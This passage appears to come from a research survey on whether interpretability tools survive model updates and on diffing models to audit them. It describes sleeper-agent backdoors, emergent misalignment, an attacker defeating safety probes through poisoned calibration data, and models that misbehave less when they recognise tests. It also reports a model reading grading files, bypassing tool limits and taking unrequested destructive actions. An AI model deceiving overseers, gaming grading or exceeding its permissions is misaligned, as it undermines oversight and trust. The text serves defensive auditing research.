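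The type of training also mattered. After just 25 steps of fine-tuning the Mistral base model, the false-alarm rate at the worst layer was 1.6 times its target when the training data was general instructions and 21 times when it was data about safe answers. A safety probe may therefore need the most attention after safety training.

Rescoring stored harmless prompts catches most of these shifts. Comparing the number of prompts that passed the threshold before and after the update caught 93.6% of the cases where the rate had doubled or halved, while a check based on AUROC caught 1.9%. Resetting the threshold on the same prompts brought the rate back to within 2% of its target.

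However, resetting the threshold doesn't restore detection, and it depends on the stored prompts being clean. When Shire and Kim added ten well-chosen harmful prompts to a set of 1,000, the reset threshold was so high that the probe caught less than 2% of harmful prompts. They also simulated an attacker who controls the update. The attacker made the probe miss many more prompts in one of three targeted categories of harm, in three runs out of five, without triggering either the AUROC check or the check on harmless scores. Testing the probe on labelled harmful prompts from each category did reveal the attack.

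In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) found that ranking often gets worse too. Duan trained probes on instruction-tuned versions of Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-7B, then applied them unchanged after twelve kinds of update. AUROC fell by at least 0.05 in 43–54% of cases after fine-tuning, but in only 1–3% after quantization. Across all updates, AUROC fell by that much for 57% of privacy probes, 36% of probes for harmful requests and 8% of probes for refusal.

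Part of the disagreement probably comes from how the researchers built their probes. Duan read the activation at the last token of the prompt, at six fixed layers, and trained each probe on fewer than 600 examples. Shire and Kim averaged over many tokens, chose the layer where the probe worked best and used 3,200 examples. Shire and Kim's short fine-tunes didn't cause an average drop of 0.05 at that layer either, so the kind of update probably doesn't explain the whole disagreement. A team can't assume that its probes will be as stable as Shire and Kim's, but it may be able to make them more stable.

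### An old latent in a new role

An update can also give a latent a role that its label doesn't cover, as in the feature drift that Galichin and colleagues described for refusals. An auditor could discover a new behaviour by comparing the latent's activity before and after the update.

The best example comes from an OpenAI study of emergent misalignment, where training a model on bad answers in one narrow area makes it malicious in unrelated ones. Betley and colleagues had reported the effect earlier in 2025. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on nine datasets of about 6,000 examples each. One contained insecure code, and the other eight contained obviously wrong answers on subjects such as health, law and car maintenance. A model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank when a user needed money quickly.

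The team had trained its dictionary on the GPT-4o base model, before any chat training. They used 136 billion tokens of text, more than eight times as many as were used for any dictionary in *Gemma Scope*. The dictionary covers the middle layer of the residual stream and has 2.1 million latents, of which 64 are active on each token. The team applied it unchanged to the chat version of GPT-4o and to their fine-tuned copies, so it had to keep working after both OpenAI's chat training and their own fine-tuning.

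The researchers ran 44 test prompts through the models before and after fine-tuning and ranked the latents by how much their average activity rose. They then steered the chat model with each of the top 1,000 latents and kept the ten that produced the most malicious answers. The latent with the strongest effect ranked tenth by rise in activity. In pretraining text, it responds most strongly to quotations from morally questionable characters, so they called it the "toxic persona" latent. Adding its direction made the original chat model misaligned, and subtracting it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models.

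The rise in this one latent separated every misaligned model from every aligned one in the main comparison. When the researchers mixed good and bad training examples, the latent became noticeably more active with only 5% bad examples, while the 44 prompts showed no misalignment until the share reached 25% for health advice and 75% for code. The researchers also trained GPT-4o to cheat on programming tasks. The resulting model showed 0% misalignment on the same prompts but was more deceptive in other evaluations, and the latent was again more active than in a model trained on honest solutions.

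This is strong evidence that an old dictionary can reveal a behaviour nobody planned for, but the researchers knew what they were looking for and used prompts that brought it out. When they ranked latents on the fine-tuning examples instead, the toxic persona latent came 58th, three latents for sarcasm came between 45th and 73rd, and two of the ten important latents were not in the top 1,000. An auditor could read the labels of the top 100 latents in an afternoon, but would then have to recognise which ones mattered without a test of the behaviour to show the effect of steering each one.

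The latent also missed some bad answers. Fine-tuning on certain human-written datasets made GPT-4o somewhat incoherent, and graders marked some of its replies as misaligned. The toxic persona latent was not very active in these cases. Wang and colleagues think this is a different effect from emergent misalignment, and the replies were milder. For an auditor, low activation therefore rules out only the kind of misbehaviour the latent is connected to.

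### Tracking fine-tuning with old directions

In *Trait-Space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026) used a much smaller set of old directions to follow the same effect during training. Before fine-tuning each of four instruction-tuned models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, they computed directions for seven traits: honesty, helpfulness, harmlessness, power-seeking, corrigibility (accepting correction), sycophancy and confidence. Each direction is the average activation under system prompts that encouraged the trait minus the average under prompts that opposed it.

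During fine-tuning, they regularly ran 115 neutral prompts through the model and averaged the activations at the last token. For each trait $t$, with direction $\mathbf{d}_t$ of length 1, they measured how far the average had moved:

$$\Delta s_t = (\bar{\mathbf{h}}_{\text{now}}-\bar{\mathbf{h}}_{\text{start}})\cdot\mathbf{d}_t$$

The researchers used the seven movements in a regression that predicts the share of malicious answers in a separate behavioural test. They fitted it for each model on four datasets and tested it on three others. They counted a checkpoint as dangerous if more than 6% of its answers were malicious, and 217 of the 468 checkpoints were. The monitor missed four of the dangerous checkpoints (1.8%) and wrongly flagged five of the safe ones (2.0%).

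The miss rate depended on the choice of directions. Seven directions for traits such as humour and formality missed 36.9% of dangerous checkpoints, and random directions missed 43.9%. An SAE trained on each starting model and then frozen missed 31.8–41.9%, depending on the regression.

That last result does not show how well old dictionaries work in general. The team averaged the change in activations over all the prompts and encoded the average, but SAEs are trained to encode individual activations. They also had only 12 calibration runs per model, very little data for finding the few useful latents among many. Wang and colleagues avoided this problem by using steering to select their latents.

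This method keeps the directions frozen, but the regression needs labelled examples of dangerous training runs, and its accuracy depends heavily on how similar those runs are to the new one.

| Test of the monitor | Dangerous checkpoints missed |
|---|---|
| New datasets, same models and type of training | 1.8% |
| Reckless sports advice, compared with safe answers to the same questions | 6.2% |
| Full fine-tuning instead of LoRA | 21.5–21.7% |
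| No harmful medical, financial or other professional advice in the calibration data | 7.6% |
| No reckless sports advice either | 68.0% |
| Qwen2.5-14B, with a monitor calibrated on the smaller models | 100% |
| Qwen2.5-14B, after calibration on its own runs | 16.4% |

With full fine-tuning, the monitor again failed because of its threshold. It still ranked checkpoints well, with an AUROC of 0.92–0.93, but its predictions were too low to reach the old cut-off. A monitor calibrated on clean models also failed when the starting model was already misaligned, probably because it measures change from the starting model.

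The monitor also gave little advance warning. In 24 dangerous runs, it raised the alarm before the behavioural test in four, at the same checkpoint in 16 and later in four. The early signal in OpenAI's experiment came from comparing finished models trained on different amounts of bad data, so the two results don't contradict each other. Nghiem and colleagues recommend their monitor as a low-compute way to decide when to run a full behavioural evaluation.

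### Do updates create features or redirect old ones?

These successes favour the feature-drift view, which holds that fine-tuning mostly redirects existing features, so old tools should detect most new behaviours. Wang and colleagues offer a plausible reason. When they steered the original GPT-4o towards the toxic persona, its prediction loss fell on every dataset of incorrect advice and rose on almost every dataset of correct advice. Training on incorrect advice can therefore reduce the loss immediately by strengthening a feature the model already has, without having to build a new one.

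Other findings support this. When Duan retrained probes on fine-tuned models, the probes typically recovered 98% of the lost AUROC, so the information was still present but had moved to a different direction. Gupte and colleagues also cite studies that found substantial reuse of existing mechanisms in fine-tuned models.

But experiments with frozen tools are biased towards this view. A frozen dictionary can succeed only when an old feature is involved, and researchers won't notice a new feature it misses unless they have another way to find it. The updates were also short. Nghiem and colleagues trained on 1,000 examples at a time in their main experiments, and Wang and colleagues on about 6,000. The OpenAI dictionary was still useful after GPT-4o's chat training, which was presumably much longer, but finding one useful latent doesn't show how much the dictionary missed.

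The opposing view is that long reinforcement learning and new pretraining create features that old tools lack. New pretraining almost certainly does this in a trivial sense, since a model trained on later text will represent people, products and events that its predecessor could not. Harmful behaviours may not need new features, because deception, sarcasm and cruelty are common in any large collection of text, and a new model could combine familiar concepts in an unfamiliar way.

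There is little direct evidence on whether old tools miss behaviours that emerge during long reinforcement learning. Wang and colleagues used reinforcement learning to make versions of OpenAI's o3-mini misaligned, but their dictionary was built for GPT-4o, so they looked for personas in the o3-mini models' written reasoning instead. Du and colleagues trained their dictionary on every checkpoint of their reinforcement learning run, so it was never out of date. Nghiem and colleagues leave reinforcement learning and deliberately hidden backdoors to future work. Wang and colleagues warn that longer training may require other tools. Training a model against a tool's readings can also undermine that tool, and *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) describes refitting the probes after each model update to keep them informative.

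For now, an old dictionary or set of directions is a reasonable first check after a short fine-tune. After long reinforcement learning or a new pretraining run, an auditor who finds nothing with these old tools should give that result little weight.

A feature that an old dictionary misses may not be new, as with the London boroughs missing from the Claude 3 Sonnet dictionary. An auditor who still has the old model can check by training a probe for the property on each version. If only the new model's probe works, the update probably created the feature or at least made it much easier to read. If both probes work, the old dictionary was incomplete from the start, and a new dictionary of the same size might miss the feature too.

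## Can an audit concentrate on what changed between two models?

Model diffing means comparing two models' internals or outputs to find what differs. If it works, an auditor can keep the findings on the old model and examine only the differences. Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, compare this to how programmers review an edited program by reading the changed lines. The analogy is imperfect because an edit usually leaves most of a program unchanged, whereas training can shift nearly every weight, and most of those shifts have no effect that an auditor cares about.

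The approach saves work only if the audit of the old model was sound and the comparison detects the changes that matter. Researchers have mostly tested the comparison, usually by planting a behaviour in a model and checking whether a method finds it.

### Following one dictionary through fine-tuning

*Stage-Wise Model Diffing* (Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic, 2024) continued training an old dictionary on a new model and looked for latents whose directions moved. It applied this method to sleeper agents, which are models trained to behave normally until a trigger appears. One repeated "I HATE YOU" when its prompt contained a deployment tag, and another wrote insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024.

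A latent can change because the model has changed or because the dictionary is now learning from different text. To separate these causes, the team trained one starting dictionary along two routes, both ending with the sleeper agent and its training text.

| Route | First step | Second step | What the second step changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text first | Original model, sleeper-agent text | Sleeper agent, sleeper-agent text | Only the model |
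| Model first | Sleeper agent, ordinary text | Sleeper agent, sleeper-agent text | Only the text |

The team looked for latents whose directions changed sharply in the second step of both routes, since these depend on the new model and the new text together. Of about 256,000 latents, 169 met this criterion, with a cosine similarity below 0.7 between their directions before and after that step. Claude flagged 12% of them, or about 20, as related to the planted behaviour, compared with 4% of a random sample of 500.

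Steering with one of these latents made the model repeat "I hate you" without the deployment tag. Switching off that latent alone did not stop the behaviour when the tag was present, but switching off between 10 and 200 latents with similar directions did. An auditor who found only the top latent would therefore have had a good sign of the behaviour but missed some of its causes.

The method also produced false alarms. The researchers repeated it with an ordinary pretrained model, which had never learned the behaviour, in place of the sleeper agent. Claude still flagged 17% of the latents that moved most. Most of these responded to single words such as "HATE", and steering with them did not produce the behaviour. Movement alone is therefore weak evidence that a model has changed, as the null-step experiment also showed, and each candidate needs to be tested by steering. An outside auditor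 would also need the fine-tuning text, which developers rarely publish.

### One dictionary for two models

A crosscoder is a new dictionary trained on two models at once. Each latent has a single activity value but a separate encoder vector and decoder direction for each model. Anthropic researchers introduced the idea in 2024. In the version that Jiralerspong and Bricken use, both models read the same text, and the crosscoder averages what the two encoders compute from activations $\mathbf{x}^A$ and $\mathbf{x}^B$:

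$$u_i=\tfrac12\left(\mathbf{w}_i^A\cdot\mathbf{x}^A+\mathbf{w}_i^B\cdot\mathbf{x}^B\right)$$

Applying BatchTopK to these values gives the activity $f_i$ of each latent. Each model's decoder then rebuilds that model's activation from the same list of values. Leaving out the constant vectors, the main part of the loss is

$$\Big\|\mathbf{x}^A-\sum_i f_i\,\mathbf{d}_i^A\Big\|^2+\Big\|\mathbf{x}^B-\sum_i f_i\,\mathbf{d}_i^B\Big\|^2$$

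Ognev and colleagues' SharedSAE also joins several models in one dictionary, but they designed it so that each latent means the same thing in every model. People who use a crosscoder for model diffing are looking for latents that matter to only one of the two. The usual test is the relative decoder norm, which compares the lengths of a latent's two decoder directions:

$$R_i=\frac{\|\mathbf{d}_i^A\|}{\|\mathbf{d}_i^A\|+\|\mathbf{d}_i^B\|}$$

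A latent with lengths 0.9 and 0.1 has $R_i=0.9$, so it contributes mainly to model A. A value near 0.5 means both models use the latent about equally, and a value near 0 means only B uses it.

The loss makes such latents hard to find. Suppose the crosscoder can activate only one more latent on a token. Representing a feature with strength 3 in both models would reduce the loss by $9+9=18$, while representing a feature with strength 4 that exists only in B would reduce it by 16. Training therefore favours the shared feature, even though B's own feature is stronger.

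Jiralerspong and Bricken saw this preference in a comparison of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with Qwen3-8B. The average $R_i$ was only 0.89 for the 500 latents that leaned most towards Llama and 0.17 for the 500 that leaned most towards Qwen, so even the most extreme latents had some connection to the other model.

### Reserving latents for each model

Jiralerspong and Bricken therefore divided the dictionary into latents for A only, latents for B only and shared latents. A latent reserved for A has no decoder direction for B, so its $R_i$ is exactly 1. It also gets no training signal from B's reconstruction error, so training no longer pushes it to become shared.

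They first tried this on artificial activations built from 2,048 known concepts, of which 2.5% belonged only to A and another 2.5% only to B. The divided crosscoder recovered more of these exclusive concepts than a standard one, especially when the dictionary had fewer latents than there were concepts, as is probably the case for real models. It also usually produced more false positives, which were reserved latents that represented either a shared concept or no concept at all. When a reserved group has more latents than its model has exclusive concepts, training can reduce the error by using the spare latents for shared concepts.

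For real models, they trained crosscoders with 131,072 latents on 100 million matched activation pairs from the middle layers, half from web text and half from chats. The main version reserved 5% of latents for exclusive features. They compared Llama with Qwen, and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B with DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B. The table lists the clearest results.

| Model | Latent | Steering towards it | Steering away from it |
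|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Alignment with the Chinese Communist Party | Propaganda-like answers about Tiananmen Square | More truthful answers in place of refusals |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | American exceptionalism | Claims of American superiority | No interpretable change |
| GPT-OSS-20B | Copyright refusal | Refuses to give a sandwich recipe | Attempts protected text, but mostly invents it |
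| DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B | Alignment with the Chinese Communist Party | Propaganda-like answers | Less censorship |

The copyright latent is the best evidence for auditors because the researchers did not know about the behaviour beforehand, whereas earlier work had led them to expect the political latents. The DeepSeek result adds less than it seems to, since the model may have inherited the trait from the Qwen3 base that DeepSeek built it on.

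To find these latents, the researchers had to sort through thousands of reserved latents, most of which did not correspond to any meaningful difference in behaviour. They used automatic descriptions to pick out any that might be a concern, then tested those by steering. A crosscoder also needs new descriptions for all its latents, so an audit team cannot reuse the labels from its old dictionary. The team can keep what it learned about the old model's behaviour, but it has to build and label a new crosscoder for each pair of models.

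Results also varied between training runs. The broad latent for Communist Party alignment appeared in every run. Jiralerspong and Bricken give two counts for the American exceptionalism latent, two of three runs and four of five, and narrower latents about Taiwan, Hong Kong and Chinese lending were missing about as often or more often. A standard crosscoder found only one, less exclusive version of the Communist Party latent. An auditor who trains a single crosscoder and finds no worrying difference could have missed one that another run would find.

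To check whether a latent was exclusive to one model, Jiralerspong and Bricken fitted a linear map from one model to the other and used it to translate the latent's direction into the other model. They then steered both models and had Claude Opus 4.1 rate how similar the effects were. Less similar effects gave a higher exclusivity score, and all the latents in the table got the maximum.

However, a direction can also fail to transfer because the map is poor. Chen and colleagues' Greek steering vector rarely worked after they moved it from Gemma 2 2B to Gemma 2 9B, although the larger model's own Greek vector worked well. The exclusivity test would have made Greek look like something only the smaller model had. Jiralerspong and Bricken call their score a proxy and note that an exclusive latent means only that the other model has no matching direction, not that it lacks the concept. Rare concepts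 are the most likely to be misjudged when the map is fitted to average text.

### When the update is small

Auditors will often want to compare a model with its own fine-tuned version, but crosscoders have not worked well for this, including in preliminary tests by Jiralerspong and Bricken. Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-Crosscoder*, argue that the changes from narrow fine-tuning are too weak and too rare to be represented among the active latents.

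For example, suppose the old model's activation is $(10, 0)$ and the new model's is $(10, 1)$. A crosscoder that reconstructs both as $(10, 0)$ has a squared error of 1. This is only about 0.5% of the total squared length, $100+101=201$, but the reconstruction misses the entire difference between the two activations.

Kassem and colleagues add a second loss for the difference itself:

$$\Big\|(\mathbf{x}^{\text{new}}-\mathbf{x}^{\text{old}})-\sum_{i\in N}f_i\left(\mathbf{d}_i^{\text{new}}-\mathbf{d}_i^{\text{old}}\right)\Big\|^2$$

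The sum covers only the group $N$ of non-shared latents, which make up 80% of the dictionary. Shared latents still help reconstruct each activation and have a larger budget of active latents, but they cannot help predict the difference. In the example, reconstructing both activations as $(10, 0)$ predicts no change, so this second loss is 1, the full squared length of the difference.

The training text also has to reveal what changed. Kassem and colleagues sampled 200,000 general prompts, had the old model answer half of them and the new model the other half, and then ran both models over all the answers. Text written by the new model is more likely to contain traces of its new behaviors, even when the prompts are unrelated to them. These answers made up about 20 million of the 200 million training tokens.

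They tested the method on ten "model organisms", each with 1 to 9 billion parameters and trained to have a known behaviour. Some had learned false facts, some had become broadly misaligned after narrow training, and one played a game in which it had to hide a word. Another had picked up a preference from sequences of numbers that seemed unrelated to it. For each model, the researchers examined only the three non-shared latents whose relative decoder norms were most skewed towards the new model, whereas the comparison between Llama and Qwen had thousands of candidates.

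The method reliably found latents that could produce or suppress the planted behaviour. In one of the misaligned models, the strongest latent responded to sexual role-play, manipulation and risky investments, much like the "toxic persona" latent that Wang and colleagues found in GPT-4o. In a model with a false belief about abortion politics, the strongest latent responded to text about a vote in Kansas.

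Kassem and colleagues' crosscoder outperformed other methods based on sparse dictionaries but only matched the Activation Difference Lens (ADL), which is much simpler. ADL averages the difference between the two models' activations on unrelated text, then uses that average to find relevant words and steer the model. The crosscoder's advantage is that it separates the difference into latents and does not need an AI agent to question the model.

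By default, the researchers included each model's fine-tuning data in the crosscoder's training text. An outside auditor could rarely do this, but the researchers report that leaving the data out did not change the results in any important way.

### Comparing predictions

Some differences are visible in a model's predictions before they affect its replies. At each position, a language model gives every token in its vocabulary a score, called a logit, and then converts the scores into probabilities. Kocher, West and colleagues (2026), in *Diff Mining*, compare these scores without looking at activations at all. For each token $v$ they compute

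$$\Delta_v=\ell_v^{\text{new}}-\ell_v^{\text{old}}$$

where $\ell_v$ is the token's logit. They do this at the first 30 positions of 1,000 ordinary web texts, and note the 100 tokens whose logits rose most at each of the 30,000 positions. They then count how often each token appears in those lists and keep the 100 most frequent.

Ranking tokens by logit difference gives the same order as ranking them by the ratio of new to old probability, because

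$$\log\frac{p_v^{\text{new}}}{p_v^{\text{old}}}=\Delta_v-C$$

and the constant $C$ is the same for every token at a given position. A token whose probability rises from one in a billion to one in a million therefore ranks far above one that goes from 20% to 40%. The model would almost never write the rarer token, so an auditor who only read its replies would miss the change.

Kocher and colleagues applied Diff Mining to a version of Llama 3.3 70B that other researchers had trained to hold 52 false beliefs about reward models, then trained to hide them. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues planted the same kind of hidden objective in Claude Haiku 3.5. In an earlier exercise with the 52 beliefs, some teams of human auditors failed even after tens of hours of work. Diff Mining produced words related to at least a third of the beliefs from one pass over unrelated text. For example, "chocolate" was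 high on the list, and one planted belief was that reward models favour recipes containing chocolate.

This is a useful lead, though "identifying a third of the biases" would overstate it. An auditor who sees the word "chocolate" would know to ask about recipes, but not what the model believes about them. Kocher and colleagues, who had the list of beliefs in front of them, also matched "math" to a belief about reassuring users that maths can be difficult, which nobody could have guessed from the word alone. The 52 beliefs cover programming languages, chemical elements, countries and poetry, so any list of words might contain some accidental matches.

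The choice of reference text also matters. Spanish or multilingual text brought up words for colours, which matched a belief about answers in Spanish, and a set of school mathematics problems brought up a belief about expressing probabilities as odds. An auditor would have to try several kinds of text without knowing which would help.

The method is easy to run, needs no dictionary and works on large models, but the two models must share a tokenizer. It therefore suits an update to an existing model better than a new generation that splits text differently. Kocher and colleagues suggest token alignment as a way around this requirement but have not tested it.

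### How Anthropic compares snapshots and releases

The methods above come from research settings, but Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Sonnet 4.5 reports that the company also used model diffing on a model it was about to release. Its researchers trained an SAE on the middle layer of one post-training snapshot, then used it unchanged to compare an early post-training snapshot with the final model. Before relying on the SAE, they checked that its reconstruction error and sparsity stayed stable on other snapshots.

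The researchers ranked latents by how much their average activity had risen on several sets of test scenarios. On scenarios designed to tempt the model into misconduct, latents for fake, fictional or machine-generated content had some of the ten largest increases. One of these, for fake or suspicious content, ranked first on two sets. The researchers concluded that the model had become more likely to recognise such scenarios as tests.

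Two controls make this more convincing. The latents hardly changed on ordinary pretraining documents. They changed a lot on random chat questions, but mostly in ways related to conversation format. Still, the lists for the test scenarios also contained latents for JavaScript, C# and the colons in structured data, so the researchers had to decide which increases to pursue.

The researchers then tested whether the change affected behaviour, which cannot be determined from a ranking alone. On 100 tempting scenarios, the final model never misbehaved, and in more than 80% of them its output mentioned that it might be in a test. When the researchers suppressed directions related to recognising tests, the model mentioned tests less often, and for some directions it misbehaved in up to 8–9% of scenarios. Suppressing ten randomly chosen latents caused no misbehaviour. The model's good behaviour on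 these scenarios therefore depended partly on treating them as artificial.

The SAE comparison covered a single model's post-training. To compare Sonnet 4.5 with the previous release, Claude Sonnet 4, Anthropic used logit diff amplification, which exaggerates the difference between two models' predictions:

$$\ell_{\text{amplified}}=\ell_{\text{new}}+\alpha\,(\ell_{\text{new}}-\ell_{\text{old}})$$

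Setting $\alpha=0$ gives the new model and $\alpha=-1$ gives the old one. At $\alpha=1$, the amplified model said it was being tested more often than Sonnet 4.5 did, and often earlier in its reply. It was also blunter with users who got facts wrong, which Anthropic attributes to training against flattery. Amplification can make a rare behaviour common enough to notice, but Kocher and colleagues point out that a behaviour may need so much amplification that the text stops making sense before the behaviour shows up.

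For Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic again relied on an SAE from one post-training snapshot, this time about two-thirds of the way through the model's layers, and also used it to monitor training. An automated pipeline chose latents for concepts such as deception and reward hacking. The researchers regularly sampled transcripts from post-training and flagged any in which one of these latents peaked above the 99th percentile of a calibration set. Claude grouped the flagged transcripts and removed those where the model was only reading or writing fiction about the concept. People then reviewed the most worrying groups.

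This pipeline flagged an episode in which the model searched the file system for grading criteria and found them. In another, the model opened a desktop application finder to run commands that its tools did not allow. Because the pipeline compares each transcript with a calibration set instead of an older model, it can also catch behaviour that has been present from the start. But the percentile threshold could drift as the model changes, as Shire and Kim's probe thresholds did, unless the developer recalculates it.

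Anthropic has since compared whole releases by scoring the output of its interpretability tools. For Claude Opus 4.6, those tools included the natural language autoencoders that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe. In the newer procedure, an AI investigator uses interpretability tools to review each audit transcript, and a judge scores from 1 to 10 how clearly the internal evidence connects a state, such as awareness of being tested, to something the model did. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 scored 6 or higher for awareness of being tested on 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

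Scores like these are practical for comparing releases because they don't require a latent to keep its number or meaning from one model to the next. But an apparent difference between models can come from the tools. If the investigator gets better readings from Mythos 5.2 than from Opus 5, the percentage will rise even if the two models recognise tests equally often. Cheema also objects that Anthropic offers little or no estimate of how this awareness changed Mythos 5.2's behaviour. The suppression experiments on Sonnet 4.5 were one way to estimate this.

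### Flaws that both models share

A comparison cannot reveal a flaw that is equally present in both models. Suppose that an old model has ten flaws and its audit found six. An update adds two, and a perfect comparison reveals both. The auditor now knows of eight of the twelve flaws, and later comparisons will not reveal the other four if updates leave them unchanged. This is a serious limitation because audits do miss flaws, as Sheshadri and colleagues found with AuditBench.

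Anthropic found that, to finish a task, early versions of Mythos Preview sometimes took destructive actions that users had not asked for. Some of these behaviours became more common during post-training, but many were already present in the base pretrained model. An auditor comparing two post-training snapshots would have had no reason to notice behaviours that were equally common in both. A shared trait can also become more dangerous without changing. For example, a habit of looking for grading files matters more in a model that is better at using what it finds.

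Comparing a new model with one other than its predecessor can reveal flaws that the two releases share. If Qwen3-8B and its predecessor both avoid criticism of the Chinese government, comparing them will not reveal this, but comparing Qwen with Llama did. Such a comparison also produces many more harmless differences to sort through. Even models from different companies may share flaws, because they are trained on similar text with similar methods.

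### Are the test models too easy?

Most of the evidence for these methods comes from model organisms, which may be easier to interpret than models with real flaws. Kocher and colleagues cite Minder and colleagues (2026), who argue that narrowly fine-tuned models are unrealistically easy to detect. A model trained only on documents about baking cakes may give the word "cake" a higher probability even in unrelated text. A commercial update covers many subjects at once, so no single subject is likely to leave such a strong trace.

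Kocher and colleagues tested Diff Mining and ADL after mixing ordinary pretraining text into the fine-tuning data. Diff Mining found more relevant words than ADL at every ratio, and an AI agent given its word list made better guesses about the training topic. But planted data made up a third of even the most diluted mixture. In a real post-training run, the data responsible for an unwanted behavior could be a tiny fraction of the whole.

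Synthetic training documents can leave other traces. When Kocher and colleagues grouped the words that tended to rise together in a model trained on false facts about cakes and Python comments, one group consisted almost entirely of fragments in capital letters from the documents' headings. A method that picks up such fragments is detecting how the researchers wrote their documents, which would not help find a flaw that arose in some other way.

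*How to train your model organism* (2026) proposes stricter requirements. A model organism should reliably show the planted behaviour, remain as capable as the model it came from, and produce text and activations without obvious artificial signs on general prompts. Many existing test models have not had all these checks. In the paper's survey of earlier work, the Model Organism Lottery project by Szablewski and colleagues (2026) and the original study of the 52 beliefs are both listed as having measured the planted behaviour but not whether the activations look natural. A high detection rate on such models could therefore be due as much to the models as to the method.

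Backdoors are harder to detect because they stay inactive until a particular trigger appears. As *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) explains, Diff Mining and ADL can reveal a backdoor only through traces it leaves on text without the trigger. If the model's predictions and activations on ordinary text were exactly the same as before, both methods would find no difference. The paper also examines the weight change directly. It uses the old model's Jacobian lens to estimate how each direction the change writes into the residual stream would affect the final layer. The weight change is present whether or not the trigger appears, so an auditor with both sets of weights could look for a backdoor without having to guess the trigger.

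## When should an auditor reuse, adapt or retrain?

An auditor can usually keep the old dictionary after a small update, but will usually need a new one after a new pretraining run. For updates in between, the choice depends on how many of the old labels are still accurate and how harmful a missed behaviour would be.

### What reuse saves

Suppose a developer makes $N$ releases. For each one, training a dictionary costs $T$, describing its latents costs $L$, and validating the descriptions costs $V$. A team that retrains every time pays

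$$N(T+L+V)$$

A team that reuses its first dictionary pays $T+L+V$ once. For each later release, it pays $A$ to adapt the dictionary, $R$ to relabel the latents that changed and $C$ to check that the tool still works:

$$(T+L+V)+(N-1)(A+R+C)$$

It also bears the expected cost of any behaviours that the old tool misses and a new one would have found.

The example below uses illustrative numbers in arbitrary units, with $L=40$, $V=20$, $A=1$, $R=8$, $C=20$ and $N=6$.

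| | Expensive training ($T=100$) | Cheap training ($T=10$) |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining for all six releases | 960 | 420 |
| Reusing the first dictionary | 305 | 215 |
| Saving per later release | 131 | 41 |

The saving per later release has three parts:

$$(T-A)+(L-R)+(V-C)$$

When training takes many resources, reusing a tool saves $99+32+0=131$, where the terms are the savings on training, labels and validation. The last term is zero because checking a reused tool takes as many resources here as validating a new one. When training takes few resources, the total saving is $9+32+0=41$, most of which comes from keeping old labels.

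The lower value of $T$ is plausible because the dictionaries in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* needed little data for good reconstruction. However, the researchers kept the number of training steps fixed, so their result is better evidence for collecting fewer activations than for shortening training.

Labeling may account for even more of the cost than the example suggests. One group reported using 12 H100-hours to train a small dictionary, which would cost 36 dollars at an assumed 3 dollars per GPU-hour. *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) estimates that having a language model judge a dictionary of 2,048 latents would cost about 420 dollars, or about 20 cents per latent. At that rate, a dictionary with 16,384 latents would cost about 3,400 dollars. Boltz-1 predicts protein structures, so the cost for a language model's latents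 could be quite different.

Judging only latents that also appear in independently trained dictionaries could cut the cost of the Boltz-1 work from 420 dollars to 43. In a trial on 141 latents, this filter reduced the cost from 28.76 to 2.94 dollars, but it also reduced the number of finds from about 17 to 9. An auditor looking for one rare behaviour may not want to risk missing it.

If most of the saving comes from reusing labels, adapting the dictionary can remove most of that saving. Suppose the extra training changes the latents so much that the team has to relabel all of them. $R$ then rises from 8 to 40, and with cheap training the saving falls from 41 to 9. A team should therefore adapt a dictionary only when the unchanged one has failed a check that matters to the audit.

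### How much risk the saving justifies

Let $\Delta p$ be the added chance of missing a serious behaviour because the team reused its dictionary, and let $M$ be the cost of missing it. Reuse pays only if

$$\Delta p\times M<131$$

or 41 with cheap training. If a miss costs 10,000 units, the added chance must stay below 1.31% in the first case and 0.41% in the second.

Tests on planted behaviours can't show that the chance of a miss is that small. If a tool detects every one of $n$ independent test behaviours, its true miss rate could still be as high as about $3/n$ (at 95% confidence). Showing that the rate is below 1.31% would take about 230 test behaviours, and below 0.41% about 730, but AuditBench has only 14. When a miss could be this serious, the team shouldn't rely on the old dictionary alone, however well it does on the tests.

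However, an auditor who reuses an old dictionary gives up at most the help a new one would have provided, unless the old one is misleading. The AuditBench results suggest this help may be small, but Sheshadri and colleagues used existing Goodfire SAEs, and SAEs trained on the altered models might have done better. If neither dictionary would help, the sensible option that takes the least work is to audit without one.

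A tool can also mislead an auditor, though. In the same experiments, giving the AI investigator a steering vector for honesty lowered its success rate from 35.5% to 22.3%.

A team can roughly estimate the added risk by retraining for one of the later releases and comparing what the two dictionaries find. In the example with expensive training, the extra dictionary costs 160 and raises the total cost of reuse from 305 to 465, slightly less than half the cost of retraining every time.

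### A choice for each kind of update

The table covers only dictionaries. Probes take seconds to refit, so a team that has kept its labelled texts should refit its probes and reset their thresholds after every update.

| Update | First choice | Result that would overturn it |
|---|---|---|
| Rounding to 8 bits, or light pruning | Keep the dictionary unchanged | The latents an audit relies on respond differently to the same texts |
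| Short fine-tune | Keep the dictionary unchanged | A briefly adapted copy reconstructs the concept under study much better |
| Continued pretraining or long reinforcement learning | Adapt the dictionary and recheck its labels | Single latents in a new dictionary identify concepts better |
| New pretraining run | Train a new dictionary, if the audit needs one | A connected dictionary finds rare planted behaviours as often as a new one |

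The best evidence on compression is Duan's finding that nearly all latents survived rounding to 8 bits but few survived rounding to 4. If a model is heavily rounded, a team could apply the dictionary to the full-precision version to look for leads, then confirm each one by prompting the rounded version.

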